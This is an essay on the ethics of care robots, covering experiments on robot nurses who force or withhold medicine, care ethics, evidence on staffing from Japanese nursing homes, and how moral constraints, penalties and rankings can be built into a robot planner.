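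The preference for respecting the patient was less stable with human nurses. If the patient died, participants rated the human nurse's two decisions equally. If the human nurse was incompetent, they approved more of her forcing the medicine on the patient than of her disobeying the physician's order (by 0.35 points), presumably because they trusted the physician's judgment over hers. Laakasuo and colleagues found a similar reversal when the human nurse was unpopular with her colleagues, in an additional experiment with 403 people recruited through Finnish student unions. They found no such reversal for robots in either experiment.

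People disapproved of nurses forcing medicine on a patient, and more strongly when the nurse was a robot. In all four main experiments, they approved less of forcing than of respecting the patient's will, averaged over human and robot nurses. The University of Helsinki's press summary, *Can robots have morals?*, goes beyond these results when it reports that people accept human nurses overruling a patient's autonomy but do not extend this trust to robots.

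### Respecting the patient or disobeying the doctor?

In the Finnish story, a nurse can respect the patient only by disobeying the physician, so participants who approved of this may have liked either the respect or the disobedience. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may want robots that can question inhumane orders. In their last experiment, approval was highest for a robot that disobeyed an AI doctor, so who gives the order also seems to matter.

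In the story by Soares and colleagues, no doctor gives an order about the patient's refusal. Participants still preferred the robot that respected her, which suggests that disobedience alone does not explain the Finnish results.

The Finnish story also makes it fairly easy to side with the patient, since the nurse knows that the medicine isn't essential. But the patient is in compulsory treatment, which makes siding with them harder. Such a patient may lack the capacity to decide, or the law may allow staff to treat them anyway, so the refusal may not be valid. The patient in the story by Soares and colleagues clearly has the capacity to decide, so that story is a better test of whether people want a robot to respect a valid refusal.

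### Why force seems worse from a robot

Soares and colleagues expected to find the same gap between robots and humans but did not. Chance is an unlikely explanation. They had planned for a sample that would give them a 90% chance of detecting an effect that explains about 2% of the variation in ratings, and the corresponding effect in the four main Finnish experiments explained between 2% and 6%. A difference between the stories is a more likely explanation, and the obvious candidate is force, because Lena only insists.

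Interviews in care homes suggest another possible explanation. Before the experiments, an anthropologist on the Finnish team visited nine homes and spoke to 30 residents aged 69 to 97. The residents heard the story of the robot nurse that forces a patient to take medicine, and their most common reactions were aversion and fear. Many worried so much about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who managed most daily activities themselves felt more threatened than those who needed the most care. A few in the latter group thought they "would get used to anything".

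The anthropologist then asked residents how they would feel if the nurse were human. Some thought that would be worse, because a human would knowingly violate the patient's autonomy. But many said they could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons or appeal to her empathy. A 73-year-old woman said a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. Residents saw the robot as a cold machine that nobody could negotiate with.

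The Finnish robot gives the patient no reason for using force. In the story by Soares and colleagues, however, Lena always explains why the medicine matters before she announces her decision, which may have made the robot's coercion less frightening. Neither research team varied force and explanation separately, so their results can't show which matters more. Soares and colleagues also report that the Finnish participants trusted human nurses more than robots whatever the nurse decided, whereas their own participants trusted the two equally.

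The wording of the Finnish story may also have contributed. The human nurse "decides" what to do, while the robot "calculates" that one option is better, which could make the robot seem colder. But the robot also calculates when it respects the patient, and participants did not rate it lower for that. So the wording could matter only if calculation seems more offensive when it leads to force.

### Do these results show that people want efficiency?

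If designers scored a robot on the share of doses that patients swallow, overriding the patient would be the efficient decision in both stories. Participants preferred the robot that accepted the refusal. This is stronger evidence against the sentence by Boch and colleagues than the mine and lifeguard studies are, because the robot works in care and could complete an ordinary care task by overriding the patient.

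Participants gave slightly higher competence scores to the Lena who insisted, and "efficient" is one of the six words on the competence scale used by Soares and colleagues. This does not clearly support Boch and colleagues, because participants gave the human nurse the same credit, so the expectation was not specific to robots. They also found the Lena who insisted less acceptable. People can recognise that a nurse is good at getting patients to take medicine and still think she should have stopped.

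When Lena insists, she justifies her decision by the patient's health, which is an appeal to beneficence. Both options therefore have a moral reason behind them, as in the mine story, so participants who sided with her when she insisted had not necessarily chosen efficiency over morality either.

Both stories also leave out how long each choice takes. If efficiency is measured in doses per hour, leaving at once could be the efficient choice, so someone who approved of the respectful robot could, in principle, have been approving of its speed. The results show only that people do not want a robot to put completing the dose above everything else.

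Few other cases in this research involve a robot limiting someone's autonomy. Wasielewska's *Expectations towards the Morality of Robots* (2021) reviews the mine study, an early version of the Finnish experiments and a survey of her own, and only the Finnish story is about a patient's autonomy. Laakasuo and colleagues mention one further survey, in which people generally considered it unacceptable for a care robot to violate a patient's autonomy. Their answers depended on how serious the patient's condition was and whether the robot repeated its request or used force.

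For her own survey, Wasielewska asked 40 students in Poland about robots in other roles. In one of her stories, the head of a hospital orders a robot surgeon to stop midway through a heart operation so that a young human surgeon can take over. The robot knows it would finish much faster and better, but it withdraws. Students rated its withdrawal as fairly right (3.55 on a scale from 0 to 5), usually because they thought a robot should obey people or the head must have had a good reason. Some had assumed that the patient's life was not at risk.

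These students accepted that a robot should give up the faster and better option, which again doesn't fit the idea that people expect robots to be efficient above all. They also approved of the robot obeying orders, unlike the Finnish participants, who approved of disobedience. Both results would make sense if people want robots to follow orders unless doing so means mistreating a patient. This is only a guess, because the study had only 40 students and used a single story about a surgeon.

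### From short stories to real care

Few participants in these experiments resembled the people a robot nurse would treat. Soares and colleagues recruited through social networks and acquaintances. About 70% of their participants were women, most had a degree, about 19% worked in health, and only 11.5% said they had ever needed care. Laakasuo and colleagues relied on library visitors, students and online panels. The 30 care-home residents came closest to real patients, but they heard only the version in which the robot used force, so the interviews can't show whether they would have welcomed a robot that respected the refusal.

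None of the participants in the experiments met a robot. Soares and colleagues showed pictures of six robots to those who had read about the robot nurse, and asked which was closest to the one they had imagined. About half chose one of the two most humanlike robots. Participants who imagined a more humanlike robot tended to find its behaviour more acceptable, but the correlation was weak (0.14). Most participants (84%) considered the situation realistic.

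The stories also end too early, when Lena either gives way or insists. They leave out the patient's reply and the follow-up that human staff are supposed to do under official guidance. Soares and colleagues conclude that a carer should accept the patient's refusal while trying to understand what she is communicating through it, but they did not test a robot that does this.

Some recent studies still use short texts. *When Robots Say No* (2025) combines computer simulations with a survey of 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, who read about robots that received unsafe commands. The robot either complied, refused out of concern for people, or refused and proposed something safer. Unlike on the medicine round, the one refusing is the robot rather than the patient. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) used videos instead of stories. Caregivers watched short clips of a delivery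 robot, a robot that lifts patients into bed, one that monitors vital signs and an exoskeleton that helps people walk, and then rated each kind.

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, came closer to real care by working in a nursing home with a total of 23 residents, care staff, therapists, relatives and bystanders. The planned robot would find a resident, remind her of a therapy session and guide her there on time, which would also save staff some work. In one group discussion, the researchers used an actual robot to show three residents possible interactions. They also interviewed participants about what mattered at each step, first asking open questions and then having them pick the three most important of 14 values named on cards.

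The values that emerged related to safety, trust, care, privacy and autonomy, and some of them conflicted. The cards included autonomy, respect and competence but not efficiency, so the exercise could not show whether anyone would have ranked efficiency above the others. Zhong and Schmiedel also highlight calmness and collaboration, which they say help make care both supportive and efficient. On this view, a robot that hurries a resident to therapy may make the home less efficient if it upsets her.

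Care staff do not all agree on when a person's wishes should prevail, which is another reason not to assume that online volunteers share their views. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues, who gave caregivers and medical staff two dilemmas about robots. In one, an older person asks a robot to stop filming in the bathroom, where its camera watches for falls. Medical staff wanted to respect the request immediately, while caregivers thought observation was part of their duty of care. In the other, an older person ignores a robot's reminders to take medicine, and the two groups reached similar decisions. In a separate project by Kim and colleagues, experts from the care and robot industries ranked the social benefits of care robots, placing technological innovation and gains for health and labour near the top and autonomy lower. The people who build and buy robots may therefore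 value autonomy less than the volunteers in these experiments do.

A patient may also refuse the robot itself. In *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, researchers showed older people and professional caregivers a video of a humanoid robot and then interviewed them about it. One older participant refused to watch the video, and another, who lived in a nursing home, hoped not to live long enough to see such robots there. Neither minded other people using the robot. The patients in Laakasuo and Soares's stories object only to the medicine, so the robot can respect their wishes by not giving it to them. If a patient objects to the robot, the home can respect her wishes only by sending a member of staff instead, and would lose the staff time the robot was supposed to save.

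## Does efficiency serve or damage care?

The staff time that a robot might save matters morally because care homes have too little of it. In Japan, 29.3% of people were 65 or older in 2024. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, report official estimates that the country will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The ratio of job offers to applicants in care is already about twice the Japanese average. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) cites a forecast that Germany will be short of up to 700,000 nursing staff by 2049, and adds that shortages put more strain on the carers who remain.

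When no carer is free, people wait for help or go without it, so a robot doesn't have to be as good as a human carer to be worth having. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of the literature on care for older people, quotes a similar argument from the philosopher Nancy Jecker. She writes that during a pandemic, the alternative to a companion robot is often isolation. The review also reports the hope that robots will make neglect and even abuse less likely by leaving carers less tired.

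Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, argues against judging care by its efficiency, but concedes that machines do not get tired or have bad moods and can follow guidelines consistently, and that monitoring devices can help prevent crises.

Wasting a carer's time is also a moral problem. Suppose two care workers have 90 minutes to help twelve residents with breakfast. If they divide their combined 180 minutes equally, each resident gets 15. If fetching trays from the kitchen takes up 36 of those minutes, each resident gets only 12. A trolley robot that fetched the trays would give every resident three minutes back, and a home that could easily afford one but refused it would be leaving its residents with hurried meals. Justice, in the sense of a fair distribution of care, therefore gives carers a reason to think about time.

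### The objection from care ethics

Care ethics is the view that good care lies in attending and responding to a particular person as well as in its results. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* traces it to Carol Gilligan, who developed it as a critique of moral theories centred on justice. The political theorist Joan Tronto later divided care into four stages, which Kimani applies to social robots one by one:

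- Attentiveness means noticing that someone needs something and treating the need as a claim on oneself. Kimani argues that robots turn this into sensing. They pick up the signals their designers chose, and a person whose distress takes another form goes unnoticed.
- Responsibility means committing oneself to meeting the need. With a robot, the carer's commitment to a person shifts towards oversight of a system, and several people and organisations share it.
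- Competence means meeting the need well. People usually measure a robot's competence by its speed, accuracy and reliability. Kimani's example is a system that dispenses the right drug at the right dose but cannot tell that the patient seems more confused than yesterday and perhaps should not have it now.
- Responsiveness means paying attention to how the person receives the care. A robot can adapt its behaviour to her reactions, but her distress cannot move or trouble it as it might a human carer.

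Kimani concludes that "efficiency is not care". Her argument is conceptual, and some parts are more persuasive than others. She says that robots such as Paro and Pepper give the same comfort whoever the person is, but later describes them as learning their users' preferences. Better technology could also narrow some of the gaps. A future medicine robot might compare a patient's speech with the previous day's and warn a nurse that the patient sounds confused. Kimani replies that such a system would still recognise only the patterns its training covered. That may be so, but in an understaffed home the realistic alternative may be a temporary nurse who has never met the patient and could miss the confusion too.

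Her point about responsiveness would still hold if robots had better sensors. If a resident wants somebody to be affected by her distress, a robot that soothes her perfectly still doesn't give her that. Kimani cites research in which patients rated AI-generated responses as highly empathetic, but trusted them less and found them less satisfying after learning that a machine had written them. This suggests that people value the effort behind a kind response as well as its wording, although the research concerned messages rather than robots in care homes.

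Kimani's main example is a man with dementia who becomes agitated and calms down when a robot plays soothing sounds. This looks like good care, but she thinks it hides the loss of what a human carer would have done. Whether there was such a loss depends partly on whether a carer would otherwise have come to keep him company. Either way, his calm could conceal a problem, such as a painful hip, that a carer might have discovered by asking why he was upset.

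The philosopher Shannon Vallor is concerned about how robots affect carers. In her view, as summarised in *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work* (Voinea and Wangmo, 2025), looking after people who are old, ill or disabled trains empathy, because carers have to recognise suffering and respond to it appropriately. It also teaches reciprocity, as people learn to be there for those who once looked after them and come to expect the same care in their own old age. If robots take over the work, carers lose this practice. Leineweber and colleagues list the same worry under "moral de-skilling", which they describe as a danger to society as a whole.

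One could object that residents are not there to improve their carers' characters. It would be wrong to leave a woman waiting for the toilet so that a nurse could practise empathy. Vallor's argument is more convincing as a point about future care, since residents will still need humans for some things and will be worse off if those humans have become less perceptive. The argument also gives some support to efficiency. Voinea and Wangmo note that overworked carers can develop "empathy fatigue", exhaustion that reduces their ability to feel for others. A machine that did some of the heavy work might therefore protect the virtue Vallor fears losing.

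### What a time score misses at breakfast

Helping someone eat is a good test of these arguments because it is both a physical task and a social occasion. Suppose a care home scores this help by minutes per meal, whether a person or a robot gives it. The time matters because long meals keep other residents waiting. The table shows how good help would score at each of Tronto's stages.

| Stage | What good help might involve | Effect on the minutes-per-meal score |
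|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Noticing that she chews on one side and asking whether a tooth hurts | Worse, because the question takes time |
| Responsibility | Making sure that someone calls the dentist | None, because this happens after the meal |
| Competence | Offering small spoonfuls and waiting until she has swallowed | Worse, because the meal takes longer |
| Responsiveness | Seeing her turn her head away and finding out whether she is full or only wants tea | Worse, because taking the plate away would be quicker |

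Some of these omissions are faults in the score that the home could correct by also recording choking, weight loss and untreated pain, which matter to anyone who judges care by its results. But scoring the share of her meal that she eats would give the robot a reason to keep pressing her after she had had enough, much as a score for swallowed doses does on the medicine round. Even a well-chosen set of health measures would leave out whether she enjoyed the meal or felt like an object on a production line. Kimani borrows the term "thin care" for treatment that succeeds technically but leaves a patient feeling unseen.

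A robot can also benefit someone in ways that a time score doesn't measure. A woman with a severe tremor might take 40 minutes to eat with a robotic arm and 20 with a carer holding the spoon. She may well prefer the 40 minutes, because she decides when to take the next mouthful. Leineweber and colleagues include such independence from other people among the possible benefits of robots. The arm might not free a carer, however. Voinea and Wangmo report research showing that robotic arms for eating, and machines for hygiene and mobility, can make the physical part of a task more efficient, but that staff still have to supervise and help.

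### Do robots save time?

Caregivers expect robots to be fairly useful. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, 298 people with professional ties to healthcare in the United States, Mexico and Chile rated how useful each of four robots would be in their job, including whether it would speed up their tasks. Participants in the United States gave a robot that delivers supplies an average of 5.0 out of 7, and one that helps patients into bed 4.7. Participants in Mexico and Chile gave them 5.4 and 5.2. The difference between the two robots is small but statistically significant.

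Their written comments suggest why lifting scored lower. One participant thought the lifting robot was rather slow and would need watching throughout, so it could lose time in a place with many patients. Another believed taking vital signs by hand was quicker than using the monitoring robot. But someone wrote that the delivery robot would "free up a person to work on something else". All of them were predicting from short videos.

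Studies of robots in use have also had mixed results. Voinea and Wangmo cite two reviews that found robots can reduce carers' physical workload, but one also found that robots may merely change the work or add to it. Eggleston and colleagues note that few studies have documented a consistent fall in support staff's workload, even though nursing staff largely agree that this should be the purpose of care robots.

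This is partly because someone has to look after the robot. Voinea and Wangmo draw on Wright's (2023) ethnographic study of the introduction of robots in Japanese care homes. Staff had to set up, move, clean, store and monitor the robots, which cut into their time with residents, and Wright warned that "caring for robots risks displacing caring for people". Hug, a lifting robot, reduced the need for touch and closeness, while Paro reduced the time carers had for residents one to one.

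The best numbers on staffing also come from Japan. Eggleston and colleagues used a 2017 national survey, and *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a summary from Eggleston's Stanford centre, Shorenstein APARC, puts the sample at about 860 nursing homes. Homes that buy robots may already be richer or better run, so simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead. The researchers therefore used the differences in how many robots prefectures (Japan's regional governments) planned to subsidise, which affected how easily a home could get one. If location did not affect staffing in any other way, differences in staffing that follow the subsidies are due to the robots.

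By this method's estimates, homes that adopted robots had less difficulty keeping staff. Their total employment was about 26% higher, with 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. All of the growth was in non-regular staff, who have flexible and often part-time contracts. This is evidence against the fear that robots push carers out of their jobs.

These effects are large for a scheme that typically paid half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The estimates would also be wrong if prefectures that subsidized more robots helped nursing homes in other ways at the same time. Eggleston and colleagues found that prefectures with and without subsidies had been similar beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

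A care home can also gain staff without saving time. It might hire more people because robots make the work bearable for those with bad backs, or because it has split full-time jobs into part-time ones. If the new carers came from other homes, the national shortage would not change. It would shrink only if flexible contracts and lighter work attracted people who would otherwise not work in care, or kept carers from leaving. Lighter work could plausibly help retain carers, since 14.3% of those who left care jobs in Japan gave lower back pain as the reason.

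*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, comes closer to showing how carers spend their time. It followed Japanese homes over time and recorded which tasks robots performed. As robots took on more of particular tasks, care workers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks. Homes with robots also used physical restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers, which are wounds caused by lying or sitting in one position for too long. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a think-tank summary of the research, reports that productivity and revenue rose by 2% after adoption, based on surveys in 2020 and 2022. These are associations, so better management could explain some of them.

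Lee and colleagues seem to contradict Wright, who saw robots take time away from residents. The kind of robot may account for much of the difference. Lee and colleagues found that the link with employment and retention was strongest for monitoring robots, which alert staff when, for example, a resident falls or gets out of bed. Once such a system works, staff don't have to fetch it from a cupboard or sit beside it, as they may with Hug or Paro. A reliable alarm could also save them many unnecessary checks at night. But the most encouraging figures therefore come largely from machines that hardly interact with residents, and they provide little evidence about whether a talking robot saves time.

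The results may also depend on Japanese rules. The homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied are non-profit by law, charge regulated prices and must meet minimum staffing ratios. Elsewhere, a home under pressure to cut costs could respond to a time-saving robot by removing a shift, and residents would get no extra minutes at breakfast.

### Opportunities and hazards in the ethical literature

Leineweber and colleagues searched the literature in early 2023 and analysed 248 publications on the ethics of social robots in care for older people. They sorted the points discussed into opportunities, hazards and unsettled questions. The opportunities and hazards fall into 60 broad categories, and the table lists those most closely related to efficiency.

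| Who is affected | Opportunities | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| People receiving care | More efficient support; less neglect by tired carers | Care that does not fit individual needs; carers who withdraw because a machine is available |
| Carers and care homes | Relief from heavy or stressful work; lower costs; easier management | Extra tasks such as cleaning the robot; interruptions; costs of training and maintenance |
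| Society | Care for everyone who needs it, including in rural areas | Robots that do not suit real care work and stand unused; moral de-skilling; a poorer idea of what care is |

Efficiency appears on both sides, because the literature treats inefficient robots as an ethical problem too. A robot that sits in a storeroom has used up money that could have paid for carers. Leineweber and colleagues don't say in their review how likely each outcome is. They deliberately did not weigh the arguments or grade the publications' quality, and they caution that much of the discussion consists of speculative hopes and fears. The number of hazards in the table therefore doesn't show whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

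Social robots are designed to take over or support social interaction, so it is odd to argue, as many supporters do, that they will free carers to spend more time talking with residents. Many of the tasks these supporters cite, such as disinfecting door handles, carrying objects and lifting, don't involve conversation, and simpler machines could do them. Staff shortages may therefore justify buying simpler machines, such as delivery trolleys, without justifying social robots.

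*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the review, includes a blunter comment from a geriatric nurse. She thought that people who use cuddly robots to sedate dementia patients left on their own have misunderstood the profession. She was objecting to how staff might use the robot. If a carer stayed in the room, the same robot could give carer and patient something to talk about.

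### Robots and meaningful work

Most arguments about saving time are about reducing the burden of care work, but Voinea and Wangmo argue that the work can also be meaningful and that designers should build robots to keep it meaningful. They identify four sources of meaning in work: using and developing skills, exercising virtues such as empathy, serving a worthwhile purpose, and fitting the work into the rest of one's life. A robot can strengthen or weaken each of them. One that takes over lifting may leave a carer more energy for comforting people, which uses more of her skill. But if she spends her shift restarting the robot, she is mostly operating a machine and may lose sight of why she took the job.

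Residents can also benefit when carers find their work satisfying, because those carers tend to show more empathy and commitment. Dissatisfied carers are more likely to burn out, and the quality of care can suffer. Voinea and Wangmo therefore recommend that robots take on strenuous work and surveillance, leave carers room for judgment and conversation, and be easy enough to use that they don't add to the workload. For relatives who provide unpaid care at home, the most valuable benefit of a robot may be a few hours of rest.

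Meaning can't settle every case, because a task may be meaningful to the carer and unpleasant for the person receiving care. A nurse might value the trust involved in washing someone who would rather wash alone with a machine's help. Meaningful work also can't make up for bad conditions. In 2017, Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. *How concerned should we be about 'carebots'?*, by Emmer De Albuquerque Green, reports that care workers in an Oxford project on AI in social care feared heavier workloads, worse pay and unpaid hours spent learning new technology. If these fears come true, some of the time a care home saves will come from its staff's unpaid hours.

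### Which care tasks suit efficiency?

Efficiency suits tasks whose value lies almost entirely in the result. One way to identify them is to ask whether a resident would lose anything if the task were done while she was out of the room. She would lose nothing if a machine took blood samples to the laboratory or disinfected the door handles, so a home can reasonably score such a machine on speed, provided it is safe. Carrying things to residents is less clear-cut. Leineweber and colleagues observe that routine jobs such as carrying objects and dressing often bring moments of personal contact. For someone with no visitors, the person who brings the clean towels may be the only one who asks how she slept. A delivery robot still makes sense, but the home should use some of the time saved to visit residents.

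Watching for falls at night also suits efficiency, since a sensor can cover many beds and residents may sleep better without staff checking on them by torchlight. The drawbacks are privacy and Kimani's concern that staff who rely on sensors will gradually stop noticing needs the sensors cannot detect. Her support is an analogy with doctors who depend too much on test results, so the risk is plausible but not established. Regular daytime visits would reduce it.

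When a carer helps someone eat, comforts them or talks with them about why they refused a tablet, much of the value lies in the exchange itself. Time still matters, because food goes cold and other people are waiting. That is a good reason to put more staff on at breakfast or let a machine fetch the trays, but a poor reason for a robot to decide that a resident has finished eating. Designers who want to prevent this have to program a constraint against it or leave the decision to a carer.

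Lifting and help with the toilet are harder to classify. The resident has to be present, and a machine may take away one of the few times anybody touches her. But lifting injures carers, and some residents may find a machine less embarrassing than a person. Leineweber and colleagues cite the view that relationships between residents and carers can improve when a robot takes over bathroom visits. However, informal carers in a study that Voinea and Wangmo describe disliked the idea of robots touching the people they looked after. A resident who can choose should usually decide for herself, and her preference may change from day to day. The home then needs enough staff for the days when she wants a person, so it can't count every lift the machine could have done as time saved.

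## How can moral limits be added to a robot that optimises, and what do they cost?

If designers don't want a robot to decide that a resident has finished eating, or to badger her until she swallows a tablet, they have to build those limits into the program that chooses its actions. They can do this in several ways, which may produce the same behaviour on a quiet day but not when the home is busy.

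### How a planner chooses

Engineers often describe a robot's task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making one decision after another when chance partly determines the results. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, define it by five components, all of which are easy to find on the medicine round:

- The states are the situations the robot can be in, such as standing beside a resident who has just refused her tablet.
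- The actions are the things it can do, such as explaining the medicine again or calling a nurse.
- The transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′), give the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. An explanation might, for instance, persuade the resident one time in five.
- The rewards, R(s, a, s′), are the points the robot gains or loses at each step.
- The starting probabilities give the chance of beginning in each state.

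A policy names an action for every state. The planner looks for the policy with the highest value, which is the total reward the robot can expect on average. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Under the best policy, the value V of each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

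The sum runs over every state s′ that could come next. A state's value is the best action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The planner can therefore accept a loss now for a larger gain later. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023) contrasts such planning with "myopic" systems, which decide each case separately.

### A refused tablet in numbers

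In this invented example, a resident refuses a pill and the robot has three options. Its designers give it 100 points if the resident takes the pill and subtract 2 points for each minute it spends, so an option's score is 100 × the chance that the resident takes the pill − 2 × the minutes spent.

| Option | Chance that she takes the dose | Minutes | Overrides her refusal? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
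| Keep pressing her | 0.90 | 5 | Yes | 80 |
| Explain and return later | 0.60 | 8 | No | 44 |
| Accept and call a nurse | 0.40 | 3 | No | 34 |

The second option shows how the planner looks ahead. Suppose the explanation takes 4 minutes and has a one in five chance of persuading her. If it fails, the robot returns for a 5-minute visit, with a 50% chance that she accepts. Ignoring the discount, the return visit is worth 100 × 0.5 − 2 × 5 = 40 points. Explaining now is therefore worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 − 2 × 4 = 44 points.

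A plain optimiser keeps pressing her, because 80 is the highest score. People liked this choice less in the experiments on robot nurses.

### Penalties, constraints and rankings

The designers could subtract a penalty from the score whenever the robot overrides a refusal. A penalty of 38 lowers the score for pressing to 42 points, so the robot explains and returns later instead.

Another option is a strict constraint, which removes pressing from the list of options before the planner compares scores. The robot again explains and returns, scoring 44 points instead of the 80 it would have scored without the constraint. This loss of 36 points is called the price of morality.

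The two methods can lead to different choices when something else in the score changes. Suppose the home is short of staff, and a manager raises the deduction for the robot's time from 2 points a minute to 5. Pressing now scores 65, explaining and returning 20, and calling a nurse 25. With the same penalty of 38, pressing still scores highest, at 27, so the robot goes back to pressing her. Under the constraint it calls a nurse, and the price of morality is 40 points. The manager only meant to account for the shortage of time, but with the penalty the change also made refusals count for less relative to time.

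In this example, a penalty works only if it is larger than the number of points the robot would gain by overriding a refusal, but a very large penalty causes trouble when the robot is unsure whether a resident has refused. Suppose the penalty is a million points, and a resident mumbles something that has a 1% chance of being a no. The expected penalty for carrying on is 10,000 points, a hundred times the value of the dose, so the robot would call a nurse whenever a resident mumbled. A constraint against any chance of overriding a refusal has the same problem, so designers need to decide how sure the robot must be that a resident hasn't refused before it carries on.

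Penalties work better than strict rules for small harms. Reminding someone to take a tablet may slightly annoy them if they are watching television, but a strict rule against annoying anybody would stop the medicine round. A penalty lets the robot weigh the annoyance against the benefit of the reminder, which is a reasonable trade-off here.

A third method ranks moral goals first. The robot finds the options that do best on the moral goal and uses the task score only to choose among them. If the goal is to avoid overriding refusals, explaining and calling a nurse tie for best, and the robot picks the one with the higher task score. With either time penalty, this gives the same results as the constraint.

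If every available option breaks a moral rule, a robot that treats the rule as a constraint has no permitted action, but a robot that ranks the moral goal above its task can still choose the least serious breach. When the moral goal comes in degrees, however, a robot that ranks it first will give up any amount of task score for the slightest moral improvement. If its first goal were to disturb residents as little as possible, it might skip a useful explanation to spare someone a few seconds of annoyance.

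### How a constraint can fail

The constraint in the example forbids pressing but doesn't limit how often the robot may return. Suppose it may return any number of times, and the resident accepts half the time on each return visit. Each return visit takes 5 minutes and leads to another if she refuses, so its value V satisfies V = 50 − 10 + 0.5V, which gives V = 80. Explaining then becomes worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 80 − 2 × 4 = 76 points.

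The robot has found a permitted way to wear her down, and the price of morality has dropped from 36 to 4. A low value can mean that the moral action also happens to serve the task, but it can also mean that the constraint has a loophole. The designers could close this one by limiting the number of return visits.

A more serious failure occurs when the refusal may not be valid. Suppose an infection has left the resident confused, she believes the tablet is poison, and she could die without it. The designers give this drug 1,000 points instead of 100, but the robot still uses the same chances and times. Pressing her scores 890, explaining and returning later scores 584, and calling a nurse scores 394. The constraint rules out pressing her, so the robot explains the medicine and goes away for a while instead of calling a nurse.

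This is a bad decision. More explanation is unlikely to help someone who thinks she is being poisoned, and a nurse could assess at once whether she has the capacity to refuse.

The designers could rewrite the rule to protect only valid refusals, but the robot would then have to judge which refusals are valid. If it judged hers invalid, it would press a frightened woman to take what she believes is poison. If it mistook deafness for confusion, it would press someone who had every right to refuse. Designers can easily overlook this problem when they use a standard Markov decision process, which treats the robot's state as fully observable. Svegliato and colleagues note that designers can use a partially observable version for harder tasks, but the robot would still need a rule for what to do when it is unsure.

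A better rule would require the robot to call a nurse whenever the drug is essential and the resident's capacity is in doubt. This leaves one option, which scores 394 points and has a price of morality of 496. That figure looks alarming only because the task score gives no credit for the nurse's competent judgment about whether the refusal should stand. The price of morality measures losses in the score the designers chose, so it will overstate the drawbacks of good care if that score is poor.

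If no nurse answers, the robot may have no permitted option left. Svegliato and colleagues call a system "unrealizable" when no policy satisfies its moral principle, and advise developers to reconsider the system's moral implications. The developers may then change the model or the ethical rules if they judge this to be safe. In a care home, they would have to do this before the robot starts work, because if the robot simply stopped, a dying woman would still be left without her medicine.

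Ranking survival and respect for refusals avoids the deadlock, but neither order is right for every patient. If survival comes first, the robot presses everyone who refuses a life-saving drug, including a competent woman who has thought about it and wants to stop treatment. If respecting refusals comes first, the confused woman may die. The robot therefore has to know which kind of patient it is dealing with or fetch someone who can find out.

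### Constraints in ethically compliant planning

Svegliato and colleagues developed the constraint approach formally. Their system has a decision-making model, which describes the task and contains no ethics, and an ethical context, which holds the morally relevant information, such as a list of forbidden states. A moral principle, ρ, then classes each policy as moral or immoral. The planner solves one problem:

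maximise the value of the policy π, subject to ρ(π)

They give two reasons for keeping ethics out of the task score. Small changes to a score can cause large, unpredictable changes in behaviour, and developers who use a single score must convert moral considerations into the task's units. The tablet example has both problems, since somebody had to decide that overriding a woman's refusal was worth 38 points, or 19 minutes of a robot's time.

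Their definition of the price of morality compares the best moral policy with the best policy that ignores morality. It takes the difference in value between the two at every state, and the price is the largest of these differences:

ψ = the maximum over states s of |V(s) under the best moral policy − V(s) under the best amoral policy|

This makes it a worst-case figure. A rule that costs nothing beside most chairs and 36 points beside one has a price of 36.

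The planner uses occupancy measures to find the best moral policy. Each one, μ(s, a), is the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s. A ban on pressing after a refusal becomes the equation μ(refused, press) = 0. Many moral rules can be written as linear conditions like this one, which standard methods can handle, but Svegliato and colleagues say that theories such as utilitarianism and Kantianism may need nonlinear ones.

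They built simplified versions of three ethical theories:

- Divine command theory becomes a list of forbidden states, and the robot may take no action that has any chance of leading to one.
- The theory of prima facie duties, in which duties can conflict and none is absolute, becomes a set of penalties for neglecting each duty. The expected total must stay within a tolerance, τ.
- Virtue ethics becomes a set of examples from a moral role model, and in each state the robot may do only what the role model did there.

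The first version would be hard to use in care if designers defined the forbidden states by harm. Almost anything a robot does near a frail person has some small chance of hurting her, so banning every such action could leave the robot unable to help. The first version works better for states the robot can reliably avoid, such as a drawer left open next to the wrong resident.

Svegliato and colleagues name elder care as an area where robots should protect people's dignity, but they tested their method on simulated self-driving cars. The cars had to cross a city on three routes, and their score depended on travel time. The table shows how much value the cars lost under each set of rules, as a percentage of the value of the best amoral policy.

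| Rules | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also slow down when there are many pedestrians | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, with the lowest tolerance | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, with the highest tolerance | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Copy a cautious driver | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Copy a cautious driver who also avoids highways and busy student areas | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

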